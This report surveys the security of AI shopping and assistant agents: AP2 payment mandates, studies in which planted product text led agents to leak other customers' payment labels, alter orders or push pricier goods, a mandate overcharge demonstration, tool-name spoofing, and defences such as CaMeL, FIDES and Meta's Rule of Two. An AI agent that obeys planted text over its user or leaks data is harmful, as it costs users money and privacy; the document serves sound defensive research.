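The shopping agent has access to nearly everything, though developers can keep the mandates and the token in ordinary code, away from the model. The model still needs product details to choose between products, so anyone who controls the router or model host can learn what the user is buying.

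| Stolen record | What it reveals | What the thief could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout Mandate | The order | Not approve a different order, because the hash wouldn't match |
| Payment Mandate | The amount and payment method | Not pay for a different order; a second payment for the same one should fail |
| Open mandates | The user's limits | Nothing without the agent's private key; with it, buy things within the limits until the mandates expire |
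| Payment token | Very little | Pay for the same order, if the credential provider has limited the token properly |

An agent must wait for a rejection before it uses an open mandate again, but a thief with the agent's key would ignore that rule. The credential provider is probably best placed to stop repeated use, because it sees every payment while each merchant sees only its own. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry time that lets the agent finish the task.

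### Tests with dishonest merchants

Several groups of researchers attacked AP2 in 2026. They left the signatures alone and manipulated what the agent read before anyone signed.

In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) built a shopping agent on AP2 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. Hidden instructions in a product's description put that product first in all ten trials. Without them, the agent ranked the shoes sensibly in all ten. In another ten trials, a dishonest user tried to make the agent reveal other customers' data and succeeded twice. With so few trials, the true rate of exposure could be from about 6% to 51%.

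*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) reports a larger test on Google's unmodified sample code for AP2 0.2. The user was honest, and the attacker was a merchant who could write anything in its product descriptions.

| What the merchant's text made the agent do | Model | Trials | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up another customer's payment methods | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50 | 90% |
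| Put a wrong price, item or payee in the order | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50 | 56% |
| Recommend a more expensive product | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 90 | 73.3% |

Both are small, cheap models from the line the sample code uses by default. The researchers also improved their wording over three rounds, after their first attempts at the lookup and the altered order succeeded only 32% and 14% of the time. But a real attacker could revise the text the same way.

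The lookup exposed labels such as "Mastercard ending in 4242", not full card numbers, and all 51 customers were fictional. The lookup worked because the agent could give the credential provider any customer's email address. Louck and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary access check on the provider's server would prevent this. Google accepted the leak as a bug of moderate severity and was working on a fix when the paper appeared.

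The attack that promoted a more expensive product will be harder to fix, because training a model to ignore strangers' instructions doesn't help when the text contains none. The text instead made false claims, for example that the cheaper product was no longer available and that the more expensive one had replaced it. The attack succeeded between 23% and 73% of the time across 17 Google models and 41% of the time with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. With Claude Opus 5 the rate was 1.2%, because that model tended to check the claim with the merchant or suggest a third product.

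Google's consumer assistant rejected the strongest version in all eight trials when the researchers pasted it into the chat, but it recommended the more expensive product in all twelve trials when it fetched a web page with the same text. A shopping agent normally fetches product descriptions, so the protection failed where such an agent would need it.

### Which limits worked

AP2's designers rely on the limits in the open mandates to contain the damage from prompt injection, which they don't expect to prevent. Google's sample agent for autonomous purchases filled in those limits, but its sample agent for purchases with the user present left them empty. Using results from 27 models, Louck and colleagues applied the same limits to purchases that planted text had manipulated.

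| What the planted text did | Purchases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sent the payment to the attacker | 634 | A list of permitted payees rejected all of them |
| Raised the price from $349 to $401.35 | 534 | A ceiling at the requested price rejected all of them |
| Added an item without changing the total | 597 | The ceiling rejected none of them |
| Promoted a more expensive product | 567 | A tight ceiling rejected all of them, but a generous budget would not |

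The researchers built a tool that compares the final order with what the merchant had displayed, which would catch the added items. The tool can't detect the more expensive product, since the order correctly lists the product and its price. In 68 successful attacks of this kind, the comparison found nothing wrong.

The researchers therefore added a rule requiring the user to confirm any product that costs more than the cheapest suitable one. The rule caught all 68. It also interrupted all 16 honest purchases where the user wanted an expensive product and had given no budget, but none of the 8 with a budget. Users can avoid most of these interruptions by stating a maximum price. However, the rule doesn't catch a poor product that the attacker sells at the lowest price.

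### A $50 camera for $80

A limit protects the user only if it matches what the user meant. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) catalogued 48 threats to AP2 0.2 in *Beyond the Mandate* and rated eight of them high. They found no complete public deployment to test, so they built their own.

In one demonstration, a user asked for a camera costing no more than $50. The merchant claimed in its terms that such a purchase might need authorisation for up to $80, and its quotation tool returned that range without naming a payee. The agent drafted an open mandate that allowed a charge of up to $80 and didn't restrict who could receive the money. The trusted surface displayed the extra $30 as headroom for the checkout, and the user approved it. The merchant then charged $80 for the same camera, and every signature was valid.

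The attack also required a weakness in the agent. An earlier software update had loosened the rule for warning the user when a mandate allowed more than the user had requested. Aviv and colleagues recommend that ordinary code enforce this rule, and that the trusted surface, like a good approval prompt, show the exact maximum and warn when anyone could receive the payment.

In another demonstration, closer to silent collection, a camera shop's competitor ran a tool server on a payments platform both used and gave its price-quotation tool nearly the same name as the genuine one. Some agents called the wrong tool. It returned correct prices, so nobody had reason to complain, but each request gave the competitor transaction numbers and amounts. The competitor could then use a live transaction number to call functions reserved for the credential provider. Tying each tool name to one approved server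 would stop the misdirected requests.

AP2 keeps the mandates and receipts as evidence for disputes, which should help a user whose agent bought something without permission. The same evidence could hurt the camera buyer, because the merchant can produce a validly signed mandate that permits $80.

### Where the payment schemes stand

AP2 is still being standardised. In April 2026 Google contributed it to the FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry group behind passkeys. Mastercard contributed Verifiable Intent, a framework it had developed with Google for recording what a user authorised. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group that is turning both into specifications. By September, Visa, Mastercard and the payments company Ant International were also working to make their agent protocols compatible (McConvey, 2026, *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*).

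A separate draft from EMVCo (2026), open for comment until 30 September, proposes a shared service where merchants, banks and networks can look up what a consumer authorised. It would help enforce a monthly budget, for example, because no single shop knows what the agent has spent elsewhere. But it would also create a new record, attractive to thieves, of what people have asked their agents to buy.

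Visa's scheme is in commercial use, but purchases by agents were still limited in late October 2026, according to Hobart-Williams's *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (2026). In December 2025 Visa had reported hundreds of controlled purchases by agents and predicted that millions of consumers would use agents to complete purchases by the 2026 holiday season. By late October it had nearly 50 AI partners in production and expected that number to double in the coming months, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (2026).

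In a survey cited in PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), 56% of consumers would let an agent search for and compare products, but only 37% would let it authorise a payment. They have some reason to hesitate. In a test that Visa (2026) published in November, 22 models attempted 15 shopping tasks and failed 42.8% of the time. The best models passed 82.2% of their attempts.

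### 70,000 identity documents in a support system

A user can dispute a fraudulent payment and replace a card, but a passport scan stays useful to a thief for years. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that an intruder had accessed its customer support data. Discord said images of about 70,000 users' government identity documents might have been exposed. The thieves claimed a much larger number, which Discord disputed.

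Discord blamed 5CA, a contractor that handled some of its support work. 5CA denied this, saying that none of its systems were involved and that it had not handled any government-issued IDs for Discord.

Nobody reported that an AI agent was involved in the theft, but the case shows what a support channel accumulates. Users had sent the images to appeal decisions about their age, and the support system kept them with names, email addresses and messages. An agent that sorts support tickets would have access to all of this, and so would anyone who took control of the agent.

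As with prompts at a model host, deleting documents early limits what an intruder can find. A support team that receives 200 identity documents a day would hold 73,000 if it kept each one for a year, but only 1,400 if it deleted each after a week.

### Proving "over 18" without a birth date

A company settling an appeal about age needs to know only whether the user is old enough. Selective disclosure lets someone prove one fact from a signed document and keep the rest hidden. AP2 uses it to hide limits that a merchant doesn't need to see.

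Suppose a government office issues a digital identity card to a woman called Anna. For each attribute, the office generates a salt, which is a long random number, and computes a hash:

hash = H(salt, attribute name, value)

H is a hash function, which nobody can reverse. The office signs the list of hashes together with a public key from Anna's phone, which keeps the matching private key. The office then sends her the signed list, the values and the salts.

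| Attribute | Value on Anna's phone | What an age check reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Anna Berg | A hash |
| Birth date | 14 March 1991 | A hash |
| Document number | X4471902 | A hash |
| Over 18 | Yes | A hash, the salt and "yes" |

When a website asks for her age, it sends a fresh random number. Anna's phone replies with the signed list, the salt and value for "over 18", and a signature over the random number. The website then makes three checks:

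1. The government's signature on the list is valid.
2. The hash of the revealed salt, name and value appears in the list.
3. The signature over the random number matches the public key in the list.

The salts prevent guessing. A century contains only about 36,500 birth dates, so without a salt the website could hash them all in a fraction of a second and see which one matched Anna's. With a random 128-bit salt, it would have to try about 3.4 × 10^38 salts for every date.

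A thief who copies Anna's reply learns that someone is over 18. The thief can't reuse the reply on another website, because that website would send a different random number, as with a passkey login. If Discord's support system had held 70,000 replies like this instead of images, the thieves would have had very little to sell.

With this method, the issuer must include "over 18" as a separate attribute, because Anna can't prove it with hashes alone while keeping her birth date hidden. If a website needs to know whether she is over 21 and the card has no such attribute, she would have to reveal her birth date.

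### The EU wallet in December 2026

The European Union plans to offer this kind of proof to all its residents through the EU Digital Identity Wallet, a mobile app for documents such as identity cards, driving licences and education records. Member states have until 24 December 2026 to introduce it, but Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported in September that 24 of the 27 would miss the deadline.

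On 2 December, Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) quoted Gatis Ozols, a senior official at the Latvian ministry responsible for the wallet, as saying that practically no country would be ready in time. The European Commission was still developing the certification requirements, and Latvia was still working on its regulations and procurement.

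The FIDO Alliance and WE BUILD, a European wallet project, already want agents to use the wallet and see it as a foundation for trust in AI agents, according to *EUDI Wallet provides baseline target for standards to enable agentic commerce* (McConvey, 2026). For now, most Europeans who need an agent to prove their age or name will have to use something else, often a scan of an identity document.

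### Websites that want the whole document

Even a finished wallet won't help if websites insist on a full document. Some have good reasons to ask for more than proof of age, such as banks, which the law requires to know who their customers are. But the wallet can send a bank a signed name, birth date and document number without a picture of the passport. A thief who stole those details could still misuse them wherever a company accepts them without further proof, but couldn't pass them off as a passport scan or use them to answer a new request from another bank's website.

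Other websites may ask for more data than they need. EU law requires organisations to register which data they will request from wallets and forbids them to request anything else. But this rule covers only requests to wallets, and people may choose not to have one. Many websites will therefore keep an alternative, the cheapest being an upload form for scans. Users can reduce their risk by keeping scans out of any mailbox or folder that an agent can read.

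### Proofs that websites can link

Anna's age proof hides her name, but companies can still use it to track her. If her phone sends the same signed list each time, a wine shop and a dating site can compare their copies and discover that they came from the same person. If she has given her name to the wine shop, the dating site can learn it too.

The usual remedy is for the issuer to supply a batch of cards, each with new salts and a new key, and for the phone to use each card only once. A batch of 30 would cover 30 age checks. The websites could then no longer match their copies, but the issuer could still identify Anna if they sent it the copies. A zero-knowledge proof can prevent this too, because it shows that Anna has a valid signature without revealing the signature. It's more complicated, and many phones' security chips don't support it directly. Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026)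 discussed whether the EU wallet can be untraceable, which was still an open question that September.

Mistakes in the software can undo this protection. Aviv and colleagues list weak salts in AP2 mandates as a threat because they can make a user's transactions linkable. Cryptography also can't prevent the two websites from linking Anna's activity if she gives both the same email address.

### Valid but unwanted disclosures

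An agent with access to a wallet could reveal too much, just as the shopping agents spent too much. Suppose Anna asks her agent to order wine, and someone has planted a false notice on the shop's page that a new rule requires the customer's full name, address and document number. If the agent agrees and the wallet lets it, the shop receives genuine data with a valid signature. An egress control wouldn't help, because the agent is supposed to contact the shop.

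The wallet should therefore limit disclosures the way a payment token limits spending. Anna could let her agent prove to any shop that she is over 18, since a copy of that proof is nearly worthless. Before releasing her name or address, the wallet would show her who is asking and what they would receive, on a screen the agent can't control. It could refuse outright to give a wine shop her document number. These limits matter more for identity data than for payments, because the bank may refund a payment, but Anna can't take back her address once a shop has it.

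## Designs that track where an agent's data may go

A digital wallet can limit what it releases, but most of what an agent reads is in mailboxes and files that have no such limits. Information-flow control adds them by using software to label each piece of data by origin and sensitivity and enforce rules on where data with each label may go. The best-known agent design that does this is CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025. Microsoft has since released a related design, FIDES, to developers. Both designs assume that planted text will sometimes fool a model, and they try to keep the user's data from leaking when that happens.

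### Why training a model isn't enough

Training makes a model less likely to obey planted text but gives no guarantee, because the model still receives that text and the user's request as one sequence of tokens. In 2025, adaptive tests defeated more than a dozen published defences, as Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*.

Newer models score much better, but a test can show only that the attacks in it failed. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested 949 combinations of a task and an attack on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 without added protection, and no attack succeeded. The paper warns that this doesn't mean the model resists attacks in general. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) notes that OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, consistently got past GPT-5.5's defences.

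As with the browser tests, a perfect score doesn't rule out a small risk. Here, attacks could still succeed up to 0.4% of the time, and an attacker can keep trying.

### Labels for trust and for readers

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) introduces FIDES and explains the two labels that most of these designs use: an integrity label, which records whether data is trusted, and a confidentiality label, which lists who may read it. Both ideas come from computer security research of the 1970s. *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that keep working across many requests, sums up the rules: sensitive data shouldn't reach a destination that lacks permission to receive it, and untrustworthy data shouldn't influence an action that requires trustworthy input.

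When an agent combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece was. Only people who may read both pieces may read the result:

readers(summary) = readers(statement) ∩ readers(letter)

Suppose a bank statement is labeled as readable by the user and an accountant, and a letter about an illness as readable by the user and a clinic. Only the user may read a summary of the two, so the agent couldn't email it to the accountant, however persuasive the request. Before each tool call, ordinary software compares the labels with a policy and blocks any call the policy forbids.

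### One request in CaMeL

CaMeL uses two models, an idea Willison proposed in 2023 as the "dual LLM pattern". *CaMeLoT* (2026), which describes a successor, explains how CaMeL divides the work. A planning model receives the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. A reading model extracts information from emails and other outside text but has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program, calls the tools and records the origin of every value.

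Suppose a user asks an agent to send a bank statement to their accountant but has never saved the accountant's address. A thief posing as the accountant's office has emailed the user a new address.

1. The planning model sees the request and the descriptions of the tools, but no emails. It writes a program that fetches the latest statement, searches the mailbox for the accountant's address and sends the statement there.
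2. The interpreter fetches the statement and stores it under a label that says it is private. Neither model sees the contents.
3. The interpreter searches the mailbox and passes the results, including the thief's email, to the reading model.
4. The reading model returns the thief's address. If the email also contains an order to forward the whole mailbox, nothing happens, because the program has no such step and the reading model can't add one.
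5. The interpreter stores the address with a label that says it came from an email.
6. The program reaches the step that sends the statement. The policy allows bank statements to go only to addresses that the user has typed or saved, so the interpreter stops the call before the mail connector receives anything.

Separating the two models would not have prevented this theft by itself. The user had asked for the statement to be sent, so sending it was part of the plan, and the thief needed to change only the address. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this a data-flow attack, and the policy in the last step blocks it. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) similarly gives an altered recipient address as an example of what CaMeL's policy checks block.

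The policy would also have blocked a genuine address found in an email. In either case, the software could show the user the address and where it came from, then ask what to do. The user would approve the accountant's real address if they recognised it, and could otherwise phone the office. Saving the address in the contacts once avoids the problem, because the program then doesn't have to search the mailbox for it.

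### AgentDojo and the cost of protection

AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark, has become the usual test for these designs. It simulates four settings: an office workspace, the chat program Slack, a bank and a travel service. An agent has to complete 97 ordinary tasks, such as sending a payment or booking a hotel. The attack tests pair each ordinary task with each of the attacker's goals in the same setting, with the attacker's instructions planted in emails, files or web pages that the agent reads. Researchers report how often the attack succeeds and how often the agent completes the user's task.

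Reports describe the 2025 version of CaMeL as stopping nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks. Kolluri and colleagues put the loss of completed tasks for designs of this type at up to 30%. Those scores came from models that are now old. In 2026, Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL again on five models. They divided AgentDojo's tools among several cooperating agents and used CaMeL without any policies, so their results measure only the effect of separating planning from reading.

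| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded with CaMeL in each agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL made a large difference for the two models that often obeyed the planted text. Flash Lite's low rate of obeying it probably reflects limited ability rather than resistance to the attack, since the model completed only 28% of the ordinary tasks.

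On a second benchmark, made up of multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, but by only 13.4 points for GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. The planning model has to write a program for data it can't see, and stronger models do this better. One of CaMeL's designers also co-wrote this paper.

Policies cost much more. Zhou and colleagues ran CaMeL with and without them on the 21 Slack tasks, alongside their own system, ELBA.

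| Model | CaMeL, no policies | CaMeL, with policies | ELBA, no policies | ELBA, with policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15 | 5 | 18 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16 | 6 | 16 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13 | 4 | 14 | 8 |

Across the four models, policies reduced the share of tasks CaMeL completed from 73% to 24%. This was a small test by the makers of a competing system, and Slack is a hard setting for CaMeL because the right steps often depend on what the agent reads. Costa and colleagues found this to be true of 43% of Slack tasks, compared with 5% of tasks in the office workspace. But most people would not accept even half that drop in completed tasks from an everyday assistant.

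CaMeL also needs more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, with GPT-4o, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens on the median task as an unprotected agent.

In Zhou and colleagues' test, every model resisted all of AgentDojo's standard attacks even with policies off, so those attacks can no longer show whether policies help. The researchers simulated a worst case in ELBA by replacing a model's instructions with the attacker's whenever the model read planted text. Without policies, 16% to 42% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the model. With policies, none of the 735 attempts per model succeeded, and the agents still completed 40% to 48% of the users' tasks. The simulation is the better test of what a policy adds because it doesn't depend on finding text that fools a particular model.

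### FIDES and decisions made along the way

CaMeL's planning model has to write its program before it reads anything. The program can include alternatives, but it can't respond to a request it doesn't cover. If a user says, "Do whatever my landlord's email asks," the planning model can't select the necessary tools in advance.

FIDES lets the agent plan as it goes. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores it in a variable and gives the planning model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without seeing the contents. It can also have an isolated model answer a narrow question about the contents, such as whether an email asks for a meeting. A yes-or-no answer can't contain an instruction, so a policy may allow the agent to act on it.

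The planning model can also open the variable and read the full text. From then on, FIDES treats the model's decisions as untrusted, and the policy blocks actions with serious consequences, such as a bank transfer, unless a person approves them. A separate rule allows data to go only to people who have permission to read it.

In Microsoft's 2025 tests with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. FIDES reduced the number to 21 without policies and to zero with them. It completed 52.5% of the banking tasks, compared with 98.8% for the unprotected agent. Many of those tasks required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids. OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, used the variables better and completed more tasks.

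Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, according to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026). The labels travel with the data automatically from one tool call to the next. Microsoft has also described prototypes for its coding agent, GitHub Copilot CLI, and for MCP connectors. In one scenario, a stranger posts a request in a public code repository asking the agent to add a comment containing information from a private repository. A rule about readers would block the comment, because anyone may read it but only the private repository's members may read the information. The same rule would stop the support agent in Park's scenario from posting customers' authentication tokens on a ticket, which egress control could not do.

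### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

A developer can reduce the risk without labelling any data. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) starts from the example of Email-Bot, an assistant that reads new messages from anyone, searches the existing mailbox and sends replies. The rule, which Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) reproduces, says that an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

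- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes state or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, such as having a person approve its actions, according to Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*. Meta intends the rule to apply until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

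The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but its last property also covers actions that don't send data out, such as deleting files. Email-Bot has all three properties. Its developer could let it read only messages from known senders, block its access to old mail, or have it write drafts for the user to send.

| | CaMeL | FIDES | Agents Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the agent chooses its steps | Before it reads outside text | As it works | At any time |
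| What stops a leak | A policy check on each tool call | A policy check on each tool call | A missing capability, or a supervisor |
| What someone has to prepare | Policies and exact descriptions of what each tool returns | Labels and policies | A decision about which capability to remove |
| Tasks it handles badly | Those whose steps depend on what the agent reads | Those that require following instructions in untrusted text | Those that need all three properties |

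The Rule of Two is much easier to adopt and would be a good starting point for a small company. But it applies to the whole session, so it can't let the accountant receive the statement while keeping it from the thief. Removing one property also doesn't always make an agent safe, although the diagram in Conffab's copy marks every pair of properties as "safe". An agent with no private data can still post a scam in the user's name if a web page contains instructions to do so.

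Memory can also connect sessions that the rule treats as separate. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how a planted document could alter an agent's long-term memory and influence an unrelated session weeks later. Labels would need to stay attached to anything the agent remembers.

### Who writes the labels and policies

A policy check applies its rule consistently, and persuasive text can't change the rule, but the protection depends on the rule and the data labels being right. CaMeL's policies are written in code, and someone has to decide what they allow, such as whether a bank statement may go to a new accountant or to the user's spouse. A company can write such rules for a payroll agent that does the same work every month, but a personal assistant gets a far wider range of requests, and few people would write code to cover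 them in advance.

The test results depend on these choices too. AgentDojo has no labels, so Costa and colleagues added their own, marking a type of data as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. This gave them a clear baseline, but it also meant the labels covered every place where an attack would appear. In real use, a developer might label calendar entries as trusted and discover later that strangers can send invitations.

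Peters-Gill and colleagues left policies out of their tests partly because any choice of policies would have been arbitrary. CaMeLoT aims to check properties of the agent's behaviour before the agent runs, using temporal logic, a formal language for rules about the order of events. This check could find a plan that breaks a rule, but it can't detect that a company forgot to include a rule.

### Labels that spread

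Labels tend to become more restrictive as an agent works. If the agent reads one untrusted email along with nine trusted ones, its summary of all ten is labelled untrusted. If it reads a document that only the user may see, everything it writes afterwards may inherit that restriction, even an unrelated note about train times.

Labels and policies can block legitimate work even when no attack is taking place. When Costa and colleagues added them to an ordinary agent that couldn't hide text in variables, its completion rate fell from 75% to 37% in the office workspace and from 93% to 20% in Slack. Hiding untrusted text in variables recovers some of the lost tasks because the text no longer reaches the planning model.

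ELBA requires the agent to write its steps in Haskell, a programming language whose type system can restrict what a program is allowed to do. The agent can give untrusted text to a second agent, which still has tools but only the privileges of the text's source. This applies the rule from Willison and Bista's exchange. ELBA completed more Slack tasks than CaMeL with policies on, but took about three times as long.

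### Approving exceptions

When a policy blocks something the user wants, the user can approve it. Kolluri and colleagues use the number of approval requests as a measure of the design, because frequent requests can cause approval fatigue.

Prudentia is a version of FIDES that gives the planning model the labels and policies so it can look for a plan that needs no approval. In AgentDojo tests with OpenAI's o4-mini, Prudentia needed about one approval for every four completed tasks, while FIDES needed one for every two. Prudentia completed 73.2% of tasks, slightly fewer than the 75.7% FIDES completed.

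Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data, which makes it trusted. If a colleague emails a list of ten jobs, one endorsement can replace ten separate approvals. This saves time, but it gives the user only one chance to notice a problem. If the email contains an eleventh job in hidden text, endorsing the email makes that job trusted too. The software should therefore show the user exactly the text that the model will receive.

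### What an action can reveal

An agent can leak private data through its choice of action, even if it never sends the data. Suppose a user says, "If I have less than $1,000 in the bank, cancel my gym membership. Otherwise, renew it." The message to the gym contains nothing from the bank, so a rule that checks only the message's contents would allow it. But anyone who knows the instruction can tell from the cancellation that the balance is below $1,000.

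A choice between two actions reveals at most one bit of information, but a choice among ten can reveal a decimal digit, so sixteen choices could reveal a 16-digit card number. Paul's attack on Claude's tool for opening web pages used this kind of leak to obtain a user's name one letter at a time.

Costa and colleagues acknowledge that FIDES doesn't prevent these leaks. Full protection would essentially forbid any action visible to outsiders once the agent has read private data, which they considered too restrictive. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical treatment of agents and information flow, objects that an attacker can make such leaks efficient.

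CaMeL limits the problem by fixing the program in advance, so planted text can influence which branch runs but can't add a new one. A company can reduce the risk further by limiting how many visible actions an agent may take after reading private data, and by watching for long series of similar actions.

Planted text can also make the agent's answer wrong without sending any data out. For example, an email could cause the reading model to return an empty summary. Labels would mark the summary as coming from untrusted text, but couldn't reveal that it was false.

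### Agents that give each other instructions

Labels can get lost when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents, each protected by CaMeL without policies. The user asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. One agent read the applicants' records from a database, a second coordinated the work, and a third sent the messages. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database.

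The first two agents followed their plans. But the coordinating agent put the summary, which contained the planted instruction, into its request to the third agent. The third agent treated the whole request as if it came from a user, so it sent the summary to Julie and also emailed it to an outside address.

The researchers' remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two channels. One carries instructions and may not contain anything from a tool. The other carries labeled data that the receiving agent's planning model can't see. No attack succeeded with this change. For GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, task completion was less than one percentage point lower than with CaMeL alone.

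### Dishonest connectors, routers and model hosts

These designs protect against hostile text but assume that the software handling the text is honest. Costa and colleagues assume that the model and its tool descriptions can be trusted, and that attackers can't observe what passes between the agent and the model. Kolluri and colleagues explicitly exclude tool poisoning. Chu argues more generally that a control in one part of an agent can't detect an attack in another.

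A malicious connector can misuse data after the policy check. With postmark-mcp, the interpreter would have approved an email to the accountant, and the connector would then have added its hidden recipient. A connector that supplies the labels can also mark a stranger's message as trusted.

A dishonest router can copy everything the two models receive. In the bank statement example, that would include the user's request and the emails from the search. The router could not copy the statement itself, which goes from the file tool to the mail tool without passing through a model. CaMeL can therefore keep some data from a router, but only data that no model needs to read.

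The router could also rewrite the plan to put the thief's address directly into the program, and an interpreter that trusts the plan would accept the address as the user's own. Checking each recipient against a contact list stored on the user's computer would still block the email. An attested enclave would keep the router's operator from reading or changing the traffic, but the model host would still receive the same prompts and could alter the same replies.

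Zhou and colleagues mention GAAP, a 2026 system that uses information-flow control to protect private data even from the company that provides the model. Keeping data from that company is practical when the agent only has to forward a bank statement, but much harder when the user wants a letter summarised.
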